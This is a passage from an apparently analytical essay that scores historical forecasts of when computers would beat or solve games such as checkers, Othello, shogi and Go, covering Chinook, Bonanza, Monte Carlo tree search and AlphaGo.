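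| Othello | Over champion | Hit | Solved | Too early (2023) |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Hit | Over champion | Already reached |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Too early | Over champion | Not scored |
| Renju | Over champion | Depends on the rules | – | – |
| Chess | World champion | Hit | Over champion | Hit |
| Draughts (10×10) | World champion | Not scored | Over champion | Not scored |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Not scored | World champion | Not scored |
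| Bridge | Grandmaster | Too early | Grandmaster | Too early |
| Go (9×9) | Grandmaster | Too early | World champion | Not scored |
| Shogi | – | – | Grandmaster | Hit |
| Go (19×19) | Amateur | Hit | Amateur | Hit |
| **Hits / too early / too late** | | **7 / 4 / 0** | | **5 / 2 / 0** |

Several of the results for 2000 rest on Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), which said that programs for checkers, Othello and Scrabble exceeded the best humans, while those for chess and backgammon were comparable to the world champion. The unscored rows lack a clear result against leading players near the deadline. In Chinese chess, for example, Hsu puts programs at professional 7-dan level in 2007, which does not establish equality with the champion. For the same reason, the table omits Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action, which were added to the forecasts in 2000. Counting shogi as a hit is fairly generous,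 since it is based on a claimed professional 2-dan level in 2007 and a win over a women's professional in 2010.

Renju is a variant of go-moku that bars the first player from making certain moves. Two researchers solved it in 2000 without the special opening rules that professionals use, a better result than forecast. In 1994, programs playing with those rules were at club level. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, called the renju entry in the forecast table a compromise between the versions with and without those rules.

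Twelve of the 18 scored forecasts were right, which is a good record, but some were easy to get right. "Amateur" in Go covers everyone from a weak club player to a strong one, and Allis fulfilled his own prediction that someone would solve go-moku by solving it two years later. All six wrong forecasts were too early, whereas the median answer in the 1989 chess poll was a few years too late.

### How the authors graded themselves

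Allis reviewed the first table in 1994, less than halfway to its deadline. Four of the five games in the "solved" column had been solved. He admitted that in 1990 the authors had known only about the solution of connect-four, although Oren Patashnik had solved qubic, a 4×4×4 version of noughts and crosses, ten years before. Of the five games in the over-champion column, only Othello had clearly reached that level. He found the bridge entry "somewhat optimistic" and would have preferred a master category, which the table did not have. For Go he made the forecast stricter, writing that any dan rating by 2000, even an amateur one, would exceed his expectations. Programs reached amateur 1-dan in about 2010, by Hsu's account.

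The 2002 survey repeated the forecasts that someone would solve awari, a board game from the mancala family, and that bridge programs would reach grandmaster level, evidently treating both as unfulfilled. It kept backgammon, Scrabble and full-size Go in the same categories and moved the other six games common to both tables up exactly one category each.

One category per decade is a reasonable rule of thumb for playing strength, but the last step, from "over champion" to "solved", is a different kind of task. A program becomes stronger than the champion by making fewer mistakes, but to solve a game it must have an answer to everything the opponent could do, including moves no sensible player would consider. Checkers and Othello both moved to "solved" in the new table, and the Othello forecast was 13 years too early.

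Van den Herik was a fairly consistent optimist, with some success. According to Allis, Van den Herik wrote in 1983 that a computer would defeat the world chess champion before 2000, which was correct. After the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in December 2006, Van den Herik declared in his editorial that chess had its overchampion, four years before the deadline in his own table. In the same piece he defended Simon's ten-year prediction as merely an optimistic estimate of the time needed, comparing it to a search algorithm that must underestimate the remaining distance to find the best path. Optimism might be useful to a researcher for that reason, but it does not make Simon's date any more accurate.

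### Why a list is better evidence than a quotation

The programmers who drew up these tables had to make a forecast for every game on the list, including games where they expected little to happen. Their forecast that Go programs would still be amateurs was right both times, but a collection of famous predictions would probably have left it out and kept the bridge forecast. The programmers also published their forecasts before the outcomes were known, in categories that they could not easily reinterpret, and Allis reprinted the 1990 table with his criticisms of it.

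The lists still have some selection bias, because they contain games for which people were already writing programs, and such games are more likely than average to see progress. The versions of the 1990 table also differ slightly, since Allis's reprint has 15 games and no entry for 9×9 Go, which Hsu's includes. The rows are not independent, because the same few people made all the forecasts and faster hardware helped nearly every program on the list. The 18 scored rows therefore carry less information than 18 forecasts by different people about unrelated events.

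### Ranking games by complexity

The forecasters used two measures to predict which games machines would master first. Allis defined both in his thesis. *State-space complexity* is the number of legal positions that can arise from the starting position. *Game-tree complexity* is the number of final positions in the search needed to establish the result of perfect play. Nobody can count these final positions exactly for a large game, so Allis estimated the number by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average game length. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 half-moves, which gives 35^80, or about 10^123. Checkers players must capture when they can, so they have only 2.8 legal moves on average, and 70 half-moves give about 10^31. For Go, 250 legal moves and 150 half-moves give about 10^360.

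The 1991 chapter used a looser version of the second measure, *decision complexity*, meaning how hard it is to choose correctly. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) repeats the chapter's example of why the number of positions alone does not show how hard a game's decisions are. Two players take turns placing stones anywhere on a Go board, and whoever first fills 181 of the 361 points wins. The game has about as many positions as Go, but the first player wins whatever moves the players make.

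| Game | Positions | Game tree | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 | 1993 |
| Awari | 10^12 | 10^32 | 2002 |
| Connect-four | 10^14 | 10^21 | 1988 |
| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 2023 |
| Qubic | 10^30 | 10^34 | 1980 |
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | No |
| Go-moku | 10^105 | 10^70 | 1992 |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | No |

The table uses the estimates Hsu gives. By his summary, the 2002 survey concluded that decision complexity matters more than the number of positions. Qubic and Othello support this. They have similar numbers of positions, but Othello's game tree is 10^24 times larger, and it was solved 43 years later. A small number of positions can also be enough to make a game solvable. Nine men's morris has a large tree, but a computer can list every position and work out its value. The survey predicted that brute force would solve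 games with few positions, and that expert knowledge, such as rules for spotting forced wins, would solve games with small trees. It concluded that no method then available could solve games that were large on both measures.

This theory predicts the order of solutions only roughly. Awari has fewer positions than connect-four but was solved 14 years later. Allis had foreseen the reason in 1994, when he wrote that awari was within reach but not a high priority for anyone. John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari with 144 processors, computing the value of all 889 billion reachable positions (Müller, 2023, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*).

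Complexity is a weaker guide to when a program will beat people. Programs beat the champions at checkers, chess and Go in order of the games' estimated game-tree complexity, but a forecaster could not have predicted from those estimates that about 20 years would separate chess and Go. Scrabble does not fit the pattern. Schaeffer and Lake put it at 10^150 positions, far more than chess, yet Scrabble programs were better than the best humans by 2001. A program with a full dictionary in memory has an advantage that the count of positions does not reflect.

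Judgments of decision complexity could also mislead. Schaeffer and Lake, using the 1991 scheme, rate checkers as more complex than 9×9 Go and the play of bridge hands. Yet programs overtook people at checkers in the 1990s, when they were still far from doing so at 9×9 Go or bridge. If the first table was based on the same ranking, that would explain why it forecast grandmaster play in both of those games by 2000.

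Allis's thesis contains a better predictor. For each game, he asked what human experts knew that programs did not, and whether deeper search could make up for it. He found that it mostly could in checkers and chess, but not in Go and bridge, where experts relied on patterns learned from experience that programs had no good way to acquire. He correctly concluded that people would stay ahead in those two games for at least ten years, "if not for much longer".

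### Checkers and the game of 1962

For decades, many people believed that computers had already won at checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and in 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* disputes both claims. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and he did not play in the major events.

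According to Schaeffer and Lake, Robert Nealey lost to Arthur Samuel's checkers program through a trivial mistake, and a year later he won a return match without losing a game. In 1965 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. Samuel knew the program was weak and apologised for the misunderstanding about its strength. But as late as 1979 a popular book on the brain called an improved version "virtually unbeatable". Schaeffer and Lake blame this belief for driving researchers from checkers to chess.

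The mathematician Richard Bellman made the clearest dated forecast, writing in 1965 that one could safely expect checkers to become "a completely decidable game" within ten years. He praised Samuel's program but based the forecast on dynamic programming, his method for breaking a problem into stages and working out the best decision at each (Bellman, 1965). In a game, this means calculating the value of a position from the values of the positions that can follow it. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (Bellman, 1964), suggested that existing computers would probably be enough for the whole game. Schaeffer and Lake, who misprint his name as Bellin, instead attribute the 1965 forecast to the publicity around the Nealey game.

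Checkers was solved in 2007, 32 years after Bellman's deadline, for a wait ratio of 0.24. That is almost the same as Simon's ratio for chess, though Bellman had a definite and sound method. He underestimated the size of the game. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and a computer that handled a million a second would need about 16 million years to get through them.

### Chinook, Tinsley and the proof

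Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. In 1990 Chinook finished second, undefeated, to the world champion Marion Tinsley at the US Open, which qualified it for a title match. The checkers federations refused to let a machine play for the human title. Tinsley resigned his title in protest, and the federations created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won its first match in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

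In July 1994, a month before the rematch, Allis thought it "not unlikely" that a computer would become the strongest checkers player in the world that year. The match did not settle the question, because Tinsley resigned due to ill health after six draws. He died the next year. Chinook had won the title from the reigning champion, which literally meets the milestone in 1994, but it had not won a game in the match. Better evidence of its strength came in 1996, when Schaeffer and Lake reported that it had lost only one of its last 242 games, over 220 of them against grandmasters. The forecast for 2000 was correct whether the milestone is dated to the match or to this later evidence.

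By then Schaeffer wanted to solve the game, and he and Lake expected a proof in "the near future". A proof looked feasible because a program needs to examine all of one side's options but only one good reply to each. They estimated that about 10^18 positions could arise in reasonable play, and in the best case a proof needs roughly the square root of that number, or 10^9. They conceded that the hard part was knowing which billion positions to examine. They also had a database with the exact value of all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces, so a search could stop as soon as it reached one of them.

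The first attempt failed in 1997, a year after the article, and the group put the project on hold. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* reports that Schaeffer thought the available computers lacked the speed and memory to go further. When he resumed in 2001, new machines repeated years of earlier database work in about a month. The group extended the database to ten pieces and 39 trillion positions, nearly 90 times as many as in 1996. The program completed the last branches of the proof on 27 April 2007. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) announced that perfect play leads to a draw.

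"The near future" turned out to be 11 years, but the forecast named no date and so has no wait ratio. Schaeffer admitted that he had misjudged the task. "Had I known 18 years ago it was this big of a problem", he said in *Perhaps Chinook, the checker-playing computer program, should be renamed "King Me"*, he would probably have done something else. Van den Herik and his co-authors did better with "solved by 2010", but when they made that forecast the project already had a method, a large database and a determined leader. They mainly had to judge whether hardware would catch up within ten years.

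Their survey also forecast how large a game computers could solve by listing every position. Scheuring (2010), in *Solved Games (I)*, says the survey predicted a rise from 10^11 positions to 10^13, and cites the solution of checkers, which has 10^21 positions, as proof that progress had far exceeded the forecast. But the checkers team listed only the 3.9 × 10^13 positions in its ten-piece database, so the forecast was fairly close.

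### Othello and backgammon

Othello programs were strong very early. In 1980 a program called The Moor won a game against the reigning world champion, and by 1994, according to Allis, several programs were rated clearly above the best human players. Michael Buro's Logistello confirmed this in 1997 by beating the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. The 1990 forecast came true years before its target date, and it required less foresight than the one for chess.

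Allis thought the chance of solving Othello in the near future was "extremely remote". The board in checkers empties as the game goes on, so a database of endings covers more and more of what can happen, whereas every move in Othello adds a disc and the number of possible positions keeps growing until near the end. Allis wrote that solving Othello in the coming decades would require discovering some unknown structure in the game. Six years later his former supervisor, van den Herik, and two colleagues predicted a solution by 2010.

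Hiroki Takizawa solved Othello in 2023, showing that it is a draw. According to Müller, Takizawa used a strong program to estimate the values of positions with 50 empty squares and picked out 2,587 of them that would together prove a draw. Searching forward from these led to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which an existing Othello program solved exactly on three supercomputers. Allis was wrong that a solution would depend on new knowledge about the game, since good guesses about where to search and a great deal of computing were enough. But his argument about the shape of the game gave a much better idea of the date than the later table did.

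Backgammon had its first famous result in 1979, when Hans Berliner's program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa. Allis, who dates the match to 1980, doubted that it meant much, because it was short and Villa seems not to have taken it seriously. A weaker player can also win a short match fairly often through lucky dice. No dated prediction of this result has been found, so there is no forecast to score.

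Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was a more convincing player. It learned from 1.5 million games of self-play and lost a match to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, 40–39. Allis thought that expected progress, possibly in hardware alone, would be enough for backgammon programs to surpass the best people. In 2001 Schaeffer still rated them only comparable to the champion, one category below the forecast for 2000. The forecast for 2010 was the same, and it was probably right, since leading players later came to rely on programs to judge their own moves. However, no match against a champion shows when programs became better.

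## Shogi: the professionals polled in 1996

It is hard to say when programs overtook the best players in shogi, as in backgammon, partly because of the players' own association. Shogi, or Japanese chess, differs from chess mainly in that a player may, instead of moving a piece, place one captured from the opponent on almost any empty square. Takizawa's *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* puts the average number of legal moves at about 80, against 35 in chess. A program therefore needs much more computing to look equally far ahead, and researchers expected machines to take longer to beat the best players at shogi than at chess.

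The extra moves alone might not have delayed machines much. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning cuts 80 moves to about nine, so a computer must become nine times as fast to look one ply further, compared with six times in chess. If hardware improved at the same pace as in the chess years, that would take about five years instead of four. Judging positions was also difficult. Losing a rook is often disastrous early in the game but can be irrelevant in the endgame, when both sides are racing to checkmate.

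### Habu's answer

In 1996 Yoshiharu Habu became the first player to hold all seven major shogi titles at once. According to Takizawa, someone asked Habu that year when a computer would beat him, and "his clear answer" was 2015.

According to later accounts, Habu's answer appeared in a poll of professionals in the 1996 edition of the shogi yearbook, 将棋年鑑, and the replies ranged from "never" to dates only a few years away. Takizawa doesn't mention the yearbook. No source close to the original has been found for the wording of the question, the number of players who replied, or any reply except Habu's, so the accuracy of the poll as a whole can't be judged.

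Takizawa's version of the question is about Habu, but at the time that was nearly the same as asking about the best player in the world. In *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析*, Yamashita (山下, 2014) calculated two kinds of rating from game results, and by both Habu was the strongest player of the previous twenty years.

### What programmers expected

Takizawa's research group wrote the first shogi program in 1974. He reports a prediction from that time, without saying who made it, that programs would need about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player. In 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and computer scientist, judged that the best programs were already at a strong 1-dan level. The forecast was at least 29 years too late, which gives a wait ratio of about 2.4.

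No dated forecast of a win over the champion has been found from a shogi programmer of the 1990s, so Habu's answer can't be compared directly with a programmer's. Three years after he gave it, the Seattle Times headline *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999) was still accurate. By 2004 another professional, Kiyokazu Katsumata, rated the top programs at about amateur 5-dan. Takizawa then expected a program to beat a professional "in the near future". He thought 2015 was a reasonable estimate for a win over Habu, though he suspected it might take a special chip like Deep Blue's.

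Iida (2009) claimed in *A computer challenging human champion in shogi*, a report on a research project that ran from 2007 to 2009, that his group's program TACOS had reached the level of the Meijin, the holder of shogi's oldest title. No public result from those years supports this.

### Bonanza and learned evaluation

Strong shogi programs of the early 2000s discarded most legal moves without examining them, using rules that took much hand tuning. *Game tree search algorithm based on realization probability* explains that shogi has so many legal moves that "one can hardly achieve state-of-the-art performance" by searching them all.

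Kunihito Hoki (保木), a chemist at Tohoku University, was new to computer shogi when he began writing his program Bonanza. In a talk about the program, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, he recalls that he came across the literature on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program that considered every legal move. He then adapted methods from his work on controlling chemical reactions to improve the *evaluation function*, the formula a program uses to score a position. He released Bonanza for free in June 2005, and it won the world computer shogi championship the following May.

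An evaluation function adds up many features of a position, such as the pieces each side holds and the safety of the kings, each multiplied by a weight. Programmers had mostly set the weights by hand. Bonanza learned them from the game records of strong players. For each position in the records, the learning procedure compares the move the player chose with every other legal move, using a short search to value the position that each one leads to. An alternative that scores higher than the player's move counts as an error, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the positions. In simplified form, it looks for the weights *w* that minimise

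Σ T( V(m, w) − V(m\*, w) ),

where m\* is the move the player chose, m is each alternative, V is the value found by the search, and T is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as the alternative's advantage grows.

The method can set far more weights than any person could. Hitoshi Matsubara, one of Japan's senior researchers on computer games, said in a 2015 lecture, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* (松原, 2015), that evaluation functions by then had tens or hundreds of millions of elements. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) dates the rapid rise in strength to about 2005, which fits Bonanza's release. Searching every move mattered less, since Gekisashi still pruned heavily when it won the world championship in 2010.

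### The limits on public matches

In September 2005 the shogi program TACOS reached a winning position against a 5-dan professional but lost. The next month the Japan Shogi Association banned its professionals from playing computers without permission. Its president, Kunio Yonenaga, later said he had asked sponsors for at least ¥100 million a game, explaining that a professional's win was not news but a loss was "a big deal".

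The ban made evidence of the programs' strength even scarcer. Takizawa had already complained that their real strength was unclear because programs and people had no tradition of playing each other under tournament conditions. In the five years after the ban, the association approved only two even matches. In the first, in March 2007, Ryūō titleholder Akira Watanabe beat Bonanza after a hard game.

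The second grew out of a conversation over drinks in 2007, when Matsubara and two colleagues from the Information Processing Society of Japan speculated that, if the country's shogi programmers worked together, a program might beat a top professional in 2010, the society's fiftieth anniversary. They planned to play a women's professional early in 2009, a male professional that autumn, and a top player, ideally Habu, in 2010. In *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, Matsubara explains that the plan was delayed because the likely sponsor withdrew and the financial crisis of 2008 made it impossible to find another.

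Only the first match took place. In October 2010 Akara 2010, a system in which Gekisashi, Bonanza and two other programs voted on each move, beat the leading women's professional, Ichiyo Shimizu. Before the game Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95% chance of winning. His private estimate was about 75%, but he felt that the person in charge should sound confident. Because Akara won, the 95% forecast would have a better Brier score for that game (0.0025) than the 75% forecast (0.0625), although honest forecasts score better on average.

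Yonenaga, a former Meijin who had retired from competition, lost to a program himself in January 2012. That game began the *Denosen*, a series of public contests between professionals and programs. In the second Denosen, on 30 March 2013, Ponanza beat Shin'ichi Sato, the first active male professional to lose to a program in public. The programs won that five-game contest with three wins, one loss and a draw. One of the professionals they beat was Hiroyuki Miura, who played in the top division of the Meijin league.

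The programs won again in 2014, 4–1, although each now ran on a single personal computer. The professionals won 3–2 in 2015, but Matsubara called this in effect a handicap match. The programmers had to freeze their software months in advance and lend it to their opponents. One program lost by breaking a rule. In another game, the professional exploited a bug he had found in the program AWAKE during practice, and its programmer resigned early, partly in protest.

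Over the three contests the programs scored 9½ points out of 15, or 63%, which corresponds to a lead of about 95 Elo points. This is good evidence that they were stronger than the professionals they played, but it doesn't show that they were stronger than the best professionals, because the association never put forward Habu or Watanabe.

### Three outcome dates

Sato's loss in 2013 is the first candidate for the outcome date. It would suit a question about when a computer would beat a professional, but it fits Habu's question poorly because Sato was far from the top.

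The second is 2015, when the Information Processing Society ended its project and declared that it had effectively reached its goal. The declaration, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (Matsubara, 2015), cited an analysis showing that programs had caught up with top professionals by February 2015. "Caught up" meant that a program would probably come out ahead over many games, though not win every time. Matsubara loosely defined a top professional as a player who had held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryūō, for several years.

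The declaration is weaker evidence than a match. It gave no figures. It cited an analysis by Yoshiyuki Kotani that had appeared in August 2014, so either the February date was a projection or the citation was wrong. Matsubara was also judging his own forecast. Soon after the Akara match, he had written that programs would reach the top professionals' level by 2015 at the latest, and he chaired the committee whose project the society declared complete. He admitted with regret that no top professional had played a program since the project began.

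The third date is 2017, when Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, Amahiko Sato, in two games in April and May. The conditions were fair to the human player. In his talk *人工知能について思うこと*, the professional Kazuki Kimura (木村) describes how the organisers settled on five hours a side because three seemed too short and six too tiring. After the match, the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ) described the contest between professionals and computers as apparently over. Sato had won the title from Habu only a year earlier, so he did not meet the society's definition of a top professional. But he was the reigning champion, so 2017 is the date most comparable to the outcome date used for other games.

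| Forecast | 2013: active professional loses | 2015: society's declaration | 2017: reigning Meijin loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habu, 1996: a computer beats him in 2015 | 2 years too late; ratio 1.1 | Exact; 1.0 | 2 years too soon; 0.90 |
| Matsubara and colleagues, 2007: a program might beat a top professional in 2010 | – | 5 years too soon; 0.38 | 7 years too soon; 0.30 |
| Matsubara, about 2011: top professional level by 2015 at the latest | – | Right | 2 years too soon |

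The other replies to the 1996 poll would be fairly easy to score if they were found. By all three measures, any predicted date before 2013 was too early, and any date after 2017, or "never", was too late. The choice of outcome date would matter only for scoring predictions that fell between 2013 and 2017.

Programs may have surpassed the best professionals before any of these three dates. Kosaku (古作), in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study of how programs changed professional openings, writes that several programs were approaching the top human level by about April 2011. If they had overtaken Habu by 2013, his forecast was at least two years too late rather than slightly too early. Restrictions on matches generally postpone the visible result, which makes early forecasts look worse than they were and late ones look better.

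In his May 2015 lecture, Matsubara thought that a program playing at full strength would already win a series against Habu. He warned that shogi might repeat what he called the tragedy of Othello, in which the champion played a program only once it was far too strong. Alternatively, the top players might never play a program and be overtaken unnoticed, which is roughly what happened with Habu. No public match between Habu and a leading program is known, so on the most literal reading his forecast was never tested.

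### Skill or the best of many guesses

A poll with enough replies will usually contain one that is nearly right. If each player had only a 5% chance of naming a year from 2013 to 2017, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64% among 20 players and over 99% among 100. If people had searched the yearbook after 2015 for the most accurate answer, Habu's answer would be no evidence of skill.

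However, Takizawa singled out Habu's answer in about 2004, long before anyone could know it was accurate. Habu was also the strongest player in the poll, so people would probably have remembered his answer whatever it was. Both facts make luck a less convincing explanation, though it can't be dismissed. Takizawa may have quoted the answer because it agreed with his own view as a programmer, and he praised Habu as one of the few professionals who recognised how much programs had improved.

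Habu's date was also closer than an estimate based on chess would have been. Matsubara puts the chess program Mac Hack at about amateur 1-dan in 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Shogi programs were at a similar level in 1995, and adding the same 30 years gives 2025, eight years after the Meijin lost.

But this is one forecast, and there is no record of how Habu arrived at it. Programs reached the top roughly when he predicted, with the help of a learning method that Hoki first applied to shogi, in his program Bonanza, nearly a decade after the forecast. Habu may have expected such an advance, or he may have underestimated the difficulty and been right only because the advance came.

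## Go: from "a hundred years" to AlphaGo

In 1997, a year after Habu gave 2015 as his date for shogi, Piet Hut made what became the best-known prediction about Go. Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, told a New York Times journalist, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and added that it might take even longer. The journalist quoted the remark again in a 2016 article, which Deccan Herald reprinted.

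In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Hut based his estimate on how badly programs played in 1997, which was a poor guide to how fast they would improve. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat all of them within a few months. The programs were certainly weak. A stronger Go player usually gives a weaker one a *handicap* of extra stones at the start, and each stone makes up for about one amateur rank. According to *Computer Go Game Records*, the professional Janice Kim gave the program Handtalk 25 stones in 1997 and still won by a few points.

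The hundred-year estimate came from one scientist outside AI, Hut, who said only that it "may" take that long, though later retellings often credit it to "AI experts". Looking back in 2016, the journalist described his view as the prevailing wisdom of the time, but others who gave numbers were less pessimistic. "Re: Computers and games", a mailing-list post (Finney, 1997), reported that the August 1997 odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, implied a chance of about 60% that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. David Levy, who had won the 1968 chess bet, gave an estimate between these two. In his HuffPost column he recalled correctly predicting that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Since then he had told people that champion level would take until about 2035, because strong Go players often can't explain why a move is good and so can't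 pass their knowledge on to programmers.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, proved them wrong in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Go has no single world champion, and Lee was no longer ranked first, but his standing was equivalent to a champion's. AlphaGo also beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but using that match as the outcome date would change each error by only a year. Hut, who had predicted a hundred years, wrote to the journalist that he was "way off, clearly." Measured against 2016, his prediction was 81 years too late, for a wait ratio of 5.3.

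### A bet on one amateur

Also in 1997, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and other enthusiasts when a program would reach 1-dan, or *shodan*. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades, which count down to 1-kyu, and then through the dan grades, which count up from 1-dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. The answers are hard to trace, but John Tromp, a researcher ranked 1-kyu, thought they were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011, and Cook accepted.

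The bet was therefore about beating Tromp, whose strength could change. By 2010 he had become a European 2-dan, which raised the target by about two ranks. The terms, as quoted by computer-go.info, also allowed any program on any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site. Shortly before the match, Tromp agreed that $5,000 was a reasonable limit for the hardware. The two had cut the match to seven games, and they then settled on a local computer for the first two and the option of a remote one for the other five.

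Tromp played the program Many Faces of Go in London at the end of December 2010. In a forum poll, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven chose the computer. Tromp won the match 4–0, and so won the bet.

Many Faces was probably not the strongest program available. Zen, a Japanese program, had a higher rating, but its author had declined to enter it. Tromp played Zen in a rematch in January 2012, which the American Go E-Journal announced as a five-game series. This time he lost 3–1, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). A program had done what Cook bet on about a year after the deadline, for a wait ratio of 0.87. Cook might well have won the original match if Tromp had stayed at 1-kyu.

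### Monte Carlo tree search

For most of the bet, faster computers did little to improve Go programs. The search methods that worked in chess need a quick way to judge the positions they reach. A chess program can start by counting the pieces, but in Go the value of a stone depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may not be clear for many moves. Programmers wrote elaborate rules for judging groups of stones, but extra computing power didn't make these rules much better.

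*Monte Carlo tree search*, which Go programmers adopted from 2006, avoids the need for such rules. To judge a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, does this many times, and counts how often each side wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the branches of its search tree to a position at the edge.
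2. It plays a random game from there to the end.
3. It records the win or loss at every position on the path back to the start, and discards the moves of the random game.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The program also needs a rule for choosing which branch to follow in the first step. In the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, it picks the move with the highest value of

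w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w is the number of those that ended in a win, N is the number of simulations through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is large for moves the program has hardly tried, so it returns to them occasionally in case the early results were bad luck. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one with seven wins in ten, even though its percentage is lower.

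Go programs now began to benefit from faster hardware, as chess programs had since the 1970s, because more computing power allowed more simulations, which gave better statistics and a deeper tree. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. In 2009 Fuego, which Schaeffer and colleagues had helped develop, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9×9 board.

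### Hsu's ten years

In October 2007, while this change was under way, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". He expected it to use the same kind of exhaustive search as Deep Blue.

His argument was more detailed than most. An average Go position has about 200 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning can cut the effective number to about the square root, or 14. Hsu proposed adding *null-move pruning*, in which the program searches a position as if it had skipped its turn. If a shallow search shows that it would still be well ahead, it stops examining that line. He thought the two techniques together would reduce the effective number to the fourth root, or less than four, compared with about six for Deep Blue in chess. Looking 12 plies ahead would then require searching about 200³ positions,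 or 8 million.

To judge each of those positions, the program must search further to determine which stones are safe. Hsu estimated that this would take between 1,000 and 1 million extra positions each. At the top of that range, the total is 8 trillion. He expected better chips, more of them and ten more years of hardware progress to contribute a factor of 100 each. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and able to search more than 100 trillion positions a second. By these figures it would have been faster than necessary, and Hsu suspected that a trillion positions a second would be enough.

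Go programmers were sceptical of the method. In the 2007 mailing-list thread *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, Erik van der Werf reported that null-move pruning had greatly reduced the search in his program but consistently made it play worse. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, explained that the shallower search hides long-term threats. Others objected to Hsu's hunch that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part in beating the best players on the full board. One wrote that he "loses credibility with this statement", although another thought it was accurate because there was no evidence yet that these methods would play such a part.

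Hsu was right about the date, since AlphaGo had beaten both Lee and Ke by his deadline of October 2017. If "within 10 years" is read as a point forecast of ten years, its wait ratio is 1.1, which makes it the most accurate long-range forecast for Go that has a clear source. He also correctly expected a large increase in computing power to make this possible, but he was wrong about how a program would use it. The critics were right about the method, since AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

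### What a straight line predicted in 2014

Handicaps and server ranks roughly show how programs improved. The Zen ranks below are from the online server KGS, as listed in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. The website computer-go.info lists Zen as reaching 3-dan a year earlier.

| Year | Program | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Lost to a 1-dan professional with 25 stones |
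| 2003 | Go++ | Beat a 5-kyu amateur with 9 stones |
| 2008 | MoGo | Beat an 8-dan professional with 9 stones |
| 2009 | Zen | 1-dan on KGS |
| 2010 | Zen | 3-dan on KGS |
| 2011 | Zen | 4-dan on KGS |
| 2012 | Zen | 5-dan on KGS |
| By 2014 | Crazy Stone | Beat a top professional with 4 stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat a 2-dan professional 5–0 with no handicap |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 with no handicap |

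From 2008 to 2014, the handicap at which a program could beat a strong professional fell from nine stones to four, about 0.8 stones a year. At that rate, it would have reached zero around the end of 2018. Starting from Handtalk's 25 stones in 1997 gives a faster rate, 1.2 stones a year, and a date of 2017. Extrapolating from Zen's climb of four ranks in three years also gives 2017. A straight-line forecast made in 2014 would therefore have been one to three years too late.

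These calculations are crude, since they rest on single games against different opponents, and very large handicaps may not measure strength evenly. The method had some general support, as *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvement in several areas of computing tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over years. But by 2014 the trend in Go seemed to be flattening. Zen had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, so by this measure programs had gained nothing in two years. Crazy Stone lost a match without a handicap to the strong amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut in 2014, though it won the first game by 1.5 points, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

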